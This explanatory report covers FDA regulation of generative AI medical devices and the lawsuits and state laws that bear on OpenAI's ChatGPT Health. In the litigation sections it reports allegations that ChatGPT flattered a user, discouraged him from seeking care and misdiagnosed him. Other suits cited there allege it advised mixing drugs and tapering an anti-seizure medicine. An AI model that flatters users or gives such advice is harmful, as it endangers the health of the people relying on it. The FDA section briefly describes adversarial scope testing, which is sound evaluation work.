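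The FDA began taking outside advice on generative AI in November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed the subject for two days. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, members disagreed about whether the agency, the manufacturers or the health systems using these products should be accountable for them. Some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Two months later, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes.

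The committee's second meeting on the subject, in November 2025, covered mental health. According to Mondaq, the FDA stressed the difference between products that a clinician supervises and products that diagnose or treat people on their own. No clinician supervises ChatGPT Health's answers, so if it is a device, it is among the products that worry the agency most.

### What the August paper leaves open

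The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance, and it does not set out what evidence companies should submit. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas about design and testing before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, but some of the ideas about monitoring after sale may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Committee members raised a version of this doubt in 2024, and Congress may have to settle it.

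The FDA's discussion paper says very little about general chatbots with no claimed medical use. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA restates that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and notes that AI tools for documentation and patient outreach may not be devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticizes the agency for not helping developers determine whether their software is a device at all. The FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of healthcare's current uses of generative AI may fall outside the focus of its device oversight, but doesn't say which.

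The paper's discussion of testing and monitoring therefore applies to OpenAI only if ChatGPT Health is already a device. The omission doesn't legally favour either side, but in practice it helps OpenAI, which can keep offering the product while the FDA works out how it would review one like it. That could take a long time. Covington points out that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

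MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the FDA's purview. This matches the agency's practice, but the FDA has not ruled that these chatbots are not devices. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that many companies will stay there until the agency clarifies what it wants. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Dexcom, for example, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. The feature gives users personal wellness recommendations based on their readings, and Dexcom said it did not need to submit it to the FDA before launch.

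### Two measures of risk

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each AI function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, from limited to severe. The least independent functions only give information, such as a score for cardiovascular risk. More independent ones direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice about using hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin is high risk. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

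The FDA has not placed ChatGPT Health on this grid. The table illustrates where some of ChatGPT Health's functions might fall, and only the chest-pain row repeats one of the agency's examples.

| What ChatGPT Health does | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what LDL cholesterol is | Gives information | Limited |
| Tells a user that her LDL result adds to her heart risk | Gives information | Moderate, as she may delay treatment |
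| Suggests eating less saturated fat | Directs an action | Limited |
| Tells a user with high ketones to see a doctor within two days | Directs an action | Severe |
| Tells a user with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department | Directs an action | Severe |
| Sends an unprompted update about a rising heart rate | Between giving information and directing an action | Moderate to severe |
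| Emails a training plan after the user approves it | Takes an action, with no clinician supervising | Limited |

One conversation could cover half of this table, because a chat that starts with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. The FDA would therefore assess long conversations. It may also rate a possible harm as more serious when the user is a patient, who usually can't check the answer.

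The FDA says that adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that directs an action does not make the answer less directive. OpenAI's promise to support medical care without replacing it would presumably make no difference either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wants a narrower framework than the FDA's, agrees with the agency about such disclaimers. But the FDA is discussing how risky a device is, not whether a product is a device, so OpenAI can still rely on its disclaimer to argue that ChatGPT Health isn't one.

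The grid is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's more relaxed statements. In January, Makary said that software "simply providing information" needed no FDA regulation, but by August the agency was treating information about chest pain as high risk. Its 2022 policy leaves symptom checkers alone because it considers them low risk, even though many advise people with chest pain. The discussion paper doesn't change that policy, but if the FDA adopts the grid, it will have to explain why the same advice is low risk in a symptom checker or start regulating some of them.

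Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would expect for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### Examining a chatbot like a doctor

The FDA reasons that no test can cover every question people will ask a chatbot. It therefore suggests testing a sample of the device's abilities, much as medical exams test a sample of a doctor's, and then checking how the device performs in more realistic conditions. The agency calls this a competency-based approach and cites several academic proposals, including one by the physician Robert Wachter and two colleagues for licensing AI.

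The testing would start with benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases that don't involve patients. Innolitics lists ten areas that the FDA might cover, depending on the device:

| Group | What the benchmarks would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies in time; staying within the device's intended scope; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical ability | Medical knowledge; asking for missing information; calculating doses and converting units; communicating clearly |
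| Consistency | Giving the same advice when a question is repeated or reworded; working equally well for different groups of people |
| Acting independently | Planning safely, noticing errors in other software and checking with a human before an irreversible step |

OpenAI would have to test the version of ChatGPT Health that people use, because the FDA wants to evaluate the finished product and "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general model, such as GPT-5.5, that companies build products on. The people grading the answers would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. Another AI could grade the answers if it met the same standard.

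The benchmarks would penalise unnecessary alarm as well as missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health would have lost marks for both in the January test.

The FDA asks for advice on how many cases a test should include. To support Ashley Alexander's 99% figure for emergency advice, OpenAI would need to test about 300 independent emergencies without a miss. That would show, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate was below 1%, because a chatbot that missed exactly 1% of emergencies would have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right.

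If the FDA wanted the same assurance for each kind of emergency, OpenAI would need thousands of cases. It could run them quickly on every new model, but doctors would have to write and grade many of them. OpenAI would also need new cases periodically, because a model's training data may include public tests, which the FDA lists as a weakness of public benchmarks.

Since benchmarks don't show how a device performs in actual care, the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, from the least to the most demanding:

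- testing the device on past questions or records from real patients
- running it alongside normal care while hiding its answers from everyone involved
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases
- following patients in a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

ChatGPT Health should probably have a prospective study of its advice on how urgently to seek care, though not every device would need one. Testing it on past records would not show whether users leave out important symptoms, as Bean and colleagues' participants did. Testing it with actors might not show this either, because they know their symptoms from a script.

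When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". That standard may be too strict for a product that people often use when no clinician is available. Comparing it with search engines would better reflect the choice those users face, but it would also let the product pass with worse advice than a doctor's.

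Lenz thinks the new terms are mostly different names for verification and validation, in which device makers already check that a product meets its specification and serves its users. Her more serious objection is that a maker should write design requirements first and base its pass marks on them, but the FDA doesn't explain how to write such requirements for a product whose answers vary. For ChatGPT Health, OpenAI would need to decide in advance what a good answer to an unpredictable question looks like.

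The benchmark for scope would be even harder for OpenAI to pass. A tester would use tricks, emotional pressure or a long conversation to try to get the device to discuss subjects outside its approved purpose. A user of a diabetes chatbot, for example, should not be able to get it to advise on chest pain. The device would fail if it went outside its purpose or if it refused too many questions within it.

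Innolitics says it advised makers in 2024 to limit their products so that nobody could use a medical device as a general chatbot like ChatGPT. OpenAI can't follow that advice because ChatGPT is a general chatbot.

The January version would have been easier to review because it had a separate health space. OpenAI could have defined a purpose for that space and tested whether the chatbot kept to it. With the current version, the FDA would have to accept a device with no clear boundary or ask OpenAI to restore one.

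### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it closely after sale. The maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

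A change plan agreed with the FDA in advance would suit a product whose model changes every few months. In the plan, OpenAI could promise to repeat the same tests on every new model and release only the models that passed. OpenAI already automatically checks health answers for factual problems, and it has far more conversations to sample than any hospital.

Innolitics argues that monitoring catches failures that no study before sale could predict, and that expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The firm is paid to take devices through FDA review, and it has lobbied for this change since 2024. The bankruptcy argument hardly applies to OpenAI. Relying on monitoring also puts the extra risk on the first users, and a popular chatbot can reach millions of people before a reviewer notices a pattern of failures.

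Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. The agency is now trying something comparable in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

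Another proposal is for companies that build devices on someone else's model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential "master file" describing the model's design, training data and known failures in healthcare, along with the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a gel capsule manufacturer telling the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug companies that use them.

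A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, so OpenAI could not use one to get ChatGPT Health approved. The file would mainly help other companies that build devices on OpenAI's models. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

The agency also discusses agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. It proposes no separate rules for them and says some may not be devices. ChatGPT Health currently does little of this, but it would move up the FDA's scale of independence if OpenAI let it book appointments or reorder medicines.

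### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them. The deadline was 19 October.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups mainly want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for how safely their products perform, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health because no doctor chooses the product or checks its answers. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that also supports innovation.

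The Chamber of Commerce likes using two measures of risk but wants clear criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would rate the same product the same way. It also worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products that fall just on the side with easier requirements. It wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before assessing its risk, but the agency's paper does not help with that decision.

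The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gives someone information to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The distinction is sensible, but ChatGPT Health can do both in the same conversation. The Chamber prefers testing specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when someone needs a clinician, to testing "competency", which it says suggests a general, human-like ability. Testing by task would make a review of ChatGPT Health more manageable, since the FDA could test its explanations of lab results separately from its advice on how urgently someone needs care.

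Device makers filed comments too, and some executives had already given their views to MedTech Dive. Elad Walach, who runs the medical imaging company Aidoc, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors. Companies that already accept FDA regulation have an interest in seeing their unregulated competitors regulated too.

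Some patient advocates want the FDA to go further than the paper does. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. This would mean abandoning the intended-use test for chatbots, which would probably require a new law in the United States. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose abandoning the test to some extent in Europe.

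It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a comment, but it had published its position four months before the paper appeared. In *Keeping Patients First* (2026), OpenAI asked the FDA to clarify when AI falls outside device regulation and to create workable routes for higher-risk systems intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also wanted a route for "generalist" medical software that would not require "exhaustive condition-by-condition submissions". It proposed that makers show safety through suitable data, representative cases and monitoring after launch, which is close to what the FDA later described.

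OpenAI has a good point about separate submissions. A review of ChatGPT Health one disease at a time might never finish, and people with symptoms don't know which disease they have. But the company does not say whether ChatGPT Health would use such a route. In the same document, it says patients can use AI for "exploring symptoms and treatment options" and for knowing when to contact a clinician before a problem becomes an emergency. The document is a policy paper and the statement is about AI in general, but the FDA could cite it as further evidence of how OpenAI wants people to use its products.

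David Blumenthal, a health policy professor at Harvard, was sceptical of OpenAI's proposals. "They're trying to have their cake and eat it too," he said (Advisory Board, 2026). Advisory Board also reports that experts found the proposals reasonable but thought they favoured the company.

The FDA has so far said only that it will use the comments to inform future guidance. It has also listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as under construction, but its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, did not tell MedTech Dive whether that guidance would cover generative AI.

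### UpDoc's clearance

UpDoc uses AI to follow up with patients between appointments. According to a June 2026 analysis by Innolitics, the FDA cleared the company's product through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025, making it the first cleared agent to use a large language model. That route did not require UpDoc to show that a language model can safely give medical advice in general.

The language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol governs the medical part, and a clinician supervises. Innolitics stresses that the FDA did not clear "an autonomous LLM physician". Reviewers can check a fixed protocol line by line, and the medical rules stay the same even if the model phrases a question oddly.

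The clearance seems to contradict what the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September. A spokesperson, Grace Davis Jamison, wrote that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that was enabled by generative AI. The most likely explanation is that the agency doesn't count UpDoc's product as a generative AI device, because the language model conducts the conversation but doesn't make the medical decision. The department did not explain its definition, so it may instead have overlooked the product. Either way, there is no sign that the FDA has authorised a device in which a generative model makes the medical judgement.

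| | UpDoc's product | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Narrow, with a defined medical task | Open-ended |
| Source of the medical advice | A fixed protocol | The language model |
| Supervision | A clinician | None |
| FDA status | Cleared through 510(k) | No announced submission |

OpenAI could borrow part of this design. When a user described chest pain or a worsening asthma attack, ChatGPT could switch to a fixed triage protocol that the FDA had reviewed, then return to answering as usual. The FDA could review the protocol once, however often OpenAI changed the model around it. In Australia, Healthdirect plans to combine ChatGPT with Infermedica's certified software on a similar principle.

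But the model would still have to detect when to hand over. Someone having a stroke may describe it clearly, while someone with early ketoacidosis may ask only why she is so thirsty. A fixed protocol can't detect the danger in that question, so the FDA would need to test whether ChatGPT does.

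## Lawsuits and state law where device rules do not apply

Someone harmed after following ChatGPT Health's advice can sue OpenAI whether or not the product is a medical device. States can also enforce their own licensing and consumer-protection laws against the company. Opponents of FDA regulation of chatbots can cite these legal protections for users, though most of them apply after an injury, and the main cases over ChatGPT's medical advice are still undecided.

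The most detailed of these cases is *Winters v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco Superior Court. It concerns the advice that GPT-4o, a model in ordinary ChatGPT, gave one man up to July 2025. OpenAI didn't announce ChatGPT Health until six months later, but the suit also asks the court to halt that product.

### What Scott Winters alleges

Scott Winters is a 55-year-old pastor in Florida. In his lawyers' account, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he started using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He had been unwell for two years, and he gradually asked more about his own health and uploaded X-rays and lab results. In October 2024, the chatbot answered a question about a numb thigh and told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and then stopped.

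On 8 June 2025, Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to leave the pulpit. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. He took leave and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. ChatGPT allegedly told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to keep still. It also allegedly said he would need at least eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

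On 13 July Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. Hours earlier, ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". He survived, but he says he lost his job and his home.

The hospital's doctors attributed Winters's embolism to his lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. They also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, the clots may have begun before ChatGPT told him to stay in the recliner. That would weaken the claim that ChatGPT's advice caused the clots, but strengthen the claim that it talked him out of care he already needed. OpenAI can reply that the emergency staff who examined him in June did not find the clots either.

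All this is one side's account, and his lawyers chose the excerpts from several hundred messages. ChatGPT Health was already running on a newer model than GPT-4o in January, although the lawyers say OpenAI built it on GPT-4o's architecture. The case is therefore little evidence of how often ChatGPT Health is wrong. It is more relevant to how people use such a product, because Winters was already doing with his records what OpenAI now invites people to do with theirs.

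### The claims and OpenAI's reply

Winters makes eight claims. Two are strict liability claims, one over the chatbot's design and one over its lack of warnings. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was not careless. Two more claims allege negligence in the design and the lack of warnings. The rest allege unlicensed medical practice, unfair competition, invasion of privacy, and carelessness by Sam Altman personally in taking charge of GPT-4o's safety testing.

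Besides damages, he wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment, in a way that users can't get around
- end a conversation automatically when the user needs immediate medical help
- destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it
- pause its consumer health products, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors find them safe

The audit would resemble the evidence the FDA requires before a company sells a device, except that a judge would order it and have to decide what counts as safe. Ending conversations could backfire by cutting off a frightened person just after the chatbot told them to call an ambulance. The court may also ask why someone injured after using GPT-4o should be able to stop a different product.

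OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it in place of medical care, diagnosis or treatment. He added that treating a chatbot as the sole explanation for someone's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT in the United States the day after Winters filed his suit.

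As of early December, news outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling in the case or a formal answer from OpenAI. California has grouped many other suits over GPT-4o before one San Francisco court, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains. The first twelve mostly allege psychological harm, including delusions and suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

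In May, before Winters asked a court to stop ChatGPT Health, the family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported that they allege ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug. Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health* reports that they also asked the court to pause the health product, and that OpenAI said the chats involved an older version that is no longer public.

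One weakness of lawsuits as protection, as that reply suggests, is that OpenAI may have replaced a model several times before a court decides whether it was defective. A San Francisco judge did act within days in April, when a woman said her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. But the judge only kept his account blocked, and OpenAI had already suspended it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Halting a nationwide product before trial would be a much bigger step.

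Lawsuits can influence companies before they are decided. In *AI in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises healthcare organisations and AI developers to treat *Winters* as an early warning, and to review what they disclose to users and how their products refer people to professional help.

### The disclaimer as a warning

In California, a maker must warn consumers of dangers it knew or could have known about. The disclaimer in OpenAI's January 2026 announcement came too late to warn Winters. His lawyers say the only warning on the product was a small label stating that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

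Someone injured after using ChatGPT Health today would face a stronger defence if they sued, because OpenAI now publishes the disclaimer that the tool is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But the disclaimer is a weak warning, since it doesn't tell users that the chatbot may mistake an emergency for something mild.

Winters also has to show that a better warning would have made a difference. OpenAI can argue that because he ignored his family and his congregation, he would have ignored a warning too. His lawyers answer that the chatbot had taught him to discount other people's advice. If a jury blamed both sides, California law would normally reduce his damages in proportion to his share of the fault, so he could still recover something.

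Even a good warning would not necessarily defeat the design claims. In California, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Winters' lawyers argue that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI already makes ChatGPT refuse some requests, such as those for copyrighted song lyrics. The comparison is imperfect because it is easier to recognise a request for lyrics than to recognise that a sore groin may be a sign of a blood clot.

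### The disclaimer as a contract term

In its consumer terms of use, OpenAI tells people not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice and limits its own liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is more. Winters had paid for ChatGPT Plus only since June 2025, so the limit would reduce his compensation for a near-fatal embolism to about $100.

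A California court would probably not enforce that limit against his main claims. The state's Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a car dealer could not use a contract to escape strict liability for a defective car. A California statute also voids contract terms that excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law.

The terms also require private arbitration for most disputes unless the user has opted out. This could matter more than the limit on damages, because other users would learn much less from a private hearing than from a public trial.

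### The disclaimer and foreseeable misuse

A maker can be liable for injuries from a use it advised against if it could reasonably have foreseen that use. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a 16-year-old's suicide, OpenAI argued against liability in its November 2025 answer by blaming the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT and citing terms he had allegedly broken. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

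That argument is much weaker for medical questions. OpenAI could hardly predict one gunman's plans, but it publishes figures on how many people ask about health each week. Winters' lawyers cite the January figure, although they wrongly describe it as covering only medical advice from GPT-4o. The disclaimer also suggests that OpenAI expected people to use the product for diagnosis, since a company has little reason to disclaim a use it does not expect.

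Foreseeable use is also easier to prove than intended use, because an injured user needs to show only that OpenAI should have expected the use. The disclaimer therefore probably protects OpenAI less in an injury case than in a dispute with the FDA.

OpenAI may have a better defence if it can persuade courts that the chatbot's answers are information rather than a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that strict product liability did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. People who compare ChatGPT Health to a medical encyclopedia could cite this decision.

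But the same judges suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to work as designed. ChatGPT also writes a new answer for each user, while a publisher sells everyone the same text. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, but only where the claims concerned the app's design. Winters' lawyers have therefore emphasised features such as ChatGPT's memory and its tendency to agree with users, as well as the advice itself.

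### Practising medicine without a licence

State laws against practicing medicine without a license depend mainly on what a person does. California's law prohibits anyone without a medical certificate from diagnosing, treating or prescribing for an illness. A disclaimer of any intent to diagnose is less useful under this kind of law than under device law, because someone who says "I'm not a doctor" and then diagnoses a patient may still have broken the law.

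Winters can't prosecute OpenAI for this crime himself, so his lawyers use the law to support a negligence claim. In California, a court can presume that a defendant who broke a safety law was careless if the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. OpenAI would then have to show that it had taken reasonable care.

It is unclear whether a company practises medicine when its software names a disease. Legislators wrote medical licensing laws for people, and a broad reading could criminalise selling any symptom checker, or even the Apple Watch's heart-rhythm app, which the FDA has authorised. Courts have good reason to avoid that result. They might limit the laws to software that presents itself as a clinician or manages a patient's treatment over time. Winters' account fits the second description fairly well.

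California allows some unlicensed practitioners, such as herbalists, to offer treatments if they tell clients in writing that they are not licensed physicians and get a signed acknowledgement. Even with this disclaimer, they may not prescribe medicines, tell clients to stop taking prescribed ones, or diagnose and treat people in ways that risk serious harm.

The restriction on stopping medicines is relevant to a suit from late October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, and that it effectively practised medicine without a licence. She died in 2026, so the case may involve newer models than GPT-4o.

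### State laws on health chatbots

States have also begun to pass laws specifically about chatbots. The main ones deal with mental health or with software that poses as a clinician:

| State law | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, H.B. 452 | May 2025 | A mental-health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its supplier may not sell users' health data |
| Nevada, A.B. 406 | July 2025 | An AI provider may not claim that its system can provide professional mental healthcare |
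| Illinois, H.B. 1806 | August 2025 | Companies may not offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional |
| California, A.B. 489 | January 2026 | AI may not use titles or phrases that imply a licensed clinician is giving the advice |
| California, S.B. 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts |

ChatGPT Health can comply with most of these rules by being open about what it is. OpenAI calls it AI and says it does not replace doctors. None of the five laws requires a company to show that its advice about chest pain or a blood test is accurate.

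Winters also relies on A.B. 489, but the law took effect almost six months after his embolism. His lawyers argue that GPT-4o implied it was a licensed clinician by speaking with a doctor's confidence and drawing on Winters's medical history. That is a broad reading, because the law refers to a "term, letter, or phrase", which more naturally means a title such as "Dr" than a confident tone.

General consumer-protection law may be more useful, because it covers what a company claims about accuracy and safety. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The attorney general alleged that the company had exaggerated how rarely its software made serious errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about the software's accuracy. A state could similarly ask OpenAI for the evidence behind Ashley Alexander's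 99% figure for emergency advice, without first deciding whether ChatGPT Health is a device.

In August 2025 Texas also began investigating Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that it said might mislead people into thinking they were getting mental healthcare. On 14 October 2026 eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and they cite dangerous medical advice among the harms (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. These cases cover much more than health, including violence, children's data and rogue agents, so they may end without a ruling on medical advice.

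### The federal challenge to state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify them and to make some broadband funding conditional on states not having them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it.

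Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over a Colorado law on AI and discrimination, arguing that the law violates its freedom of speech by requiring changes to how it trains its chatbot, Grok. On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the suit. Three days later, a judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, Faegre Drinker (2026) reported.

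That case is not about health, but a developer could use the same argument against a law regulating a chatbot's medical answers. A ban on pretending to be a doctor should be easier to defend, because the Constitution gives little protection to false claims to hold a licence. Negligence, product liability and medical licensing laws are less obvious targets for the administration, since they apply to everyone and are much older than AI.

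### How device status would change a lawsuit

If ChatGPT Health were a device, federal law might protect OpenAI from some of these claims. In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing device requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. A jury's verdict can count as such a requirement, because it means the maker should have used a different design or warning.

A Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of the catheter barred the family's claims about its design and labelling. The agency had examined the safety of that particular device, and the maker could not change it significantly without permission. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a remedy.

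The Court had ruled differently in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), about a pacemaker that failed. The pacemaker had reached the market through ordinary clearance, where the FDA mainly checks that a device is equivalent to an older one. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, and let Lora Lohr's claims go ahead.

| Status of ChatGPT Health | Likely effect on injury claims under state law |
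|---|---|
| Not a device | Device law bars none of them |
| Cleared as equivalent to an older device | Bars few of them |
| Authorised through De Novo | Unsettled, and may depend on the FDA's rules for that type of device |
| Premarket approval | Bars most claims about design and warnings |

By keeping ChatGPT Health outside device law, OpenAI gives up a possible defense against state-law claims, but probably a weak one. If the product were regulated as a device, it would be more likely to go through De Novo than premarket approval. The FDA might then require a particular warning, which could block a claim that OpenAI should have worded the warning differently. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a claim about tampon warnings for this reason. A claim that the chatbot had given dangerous advice would be much more likely to survive.

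Premarket approval would require the most evidence before sale, but it would also bar most legal claims by people the product injured.

De Novo authorization would still help OpenAI in front of a jury, which may be more sympathetic to a company whose product the FDA has reviewed. But device makers must file injury reports with the FDA, which publishes them, and lawyers for injured users could search them for similar cases.
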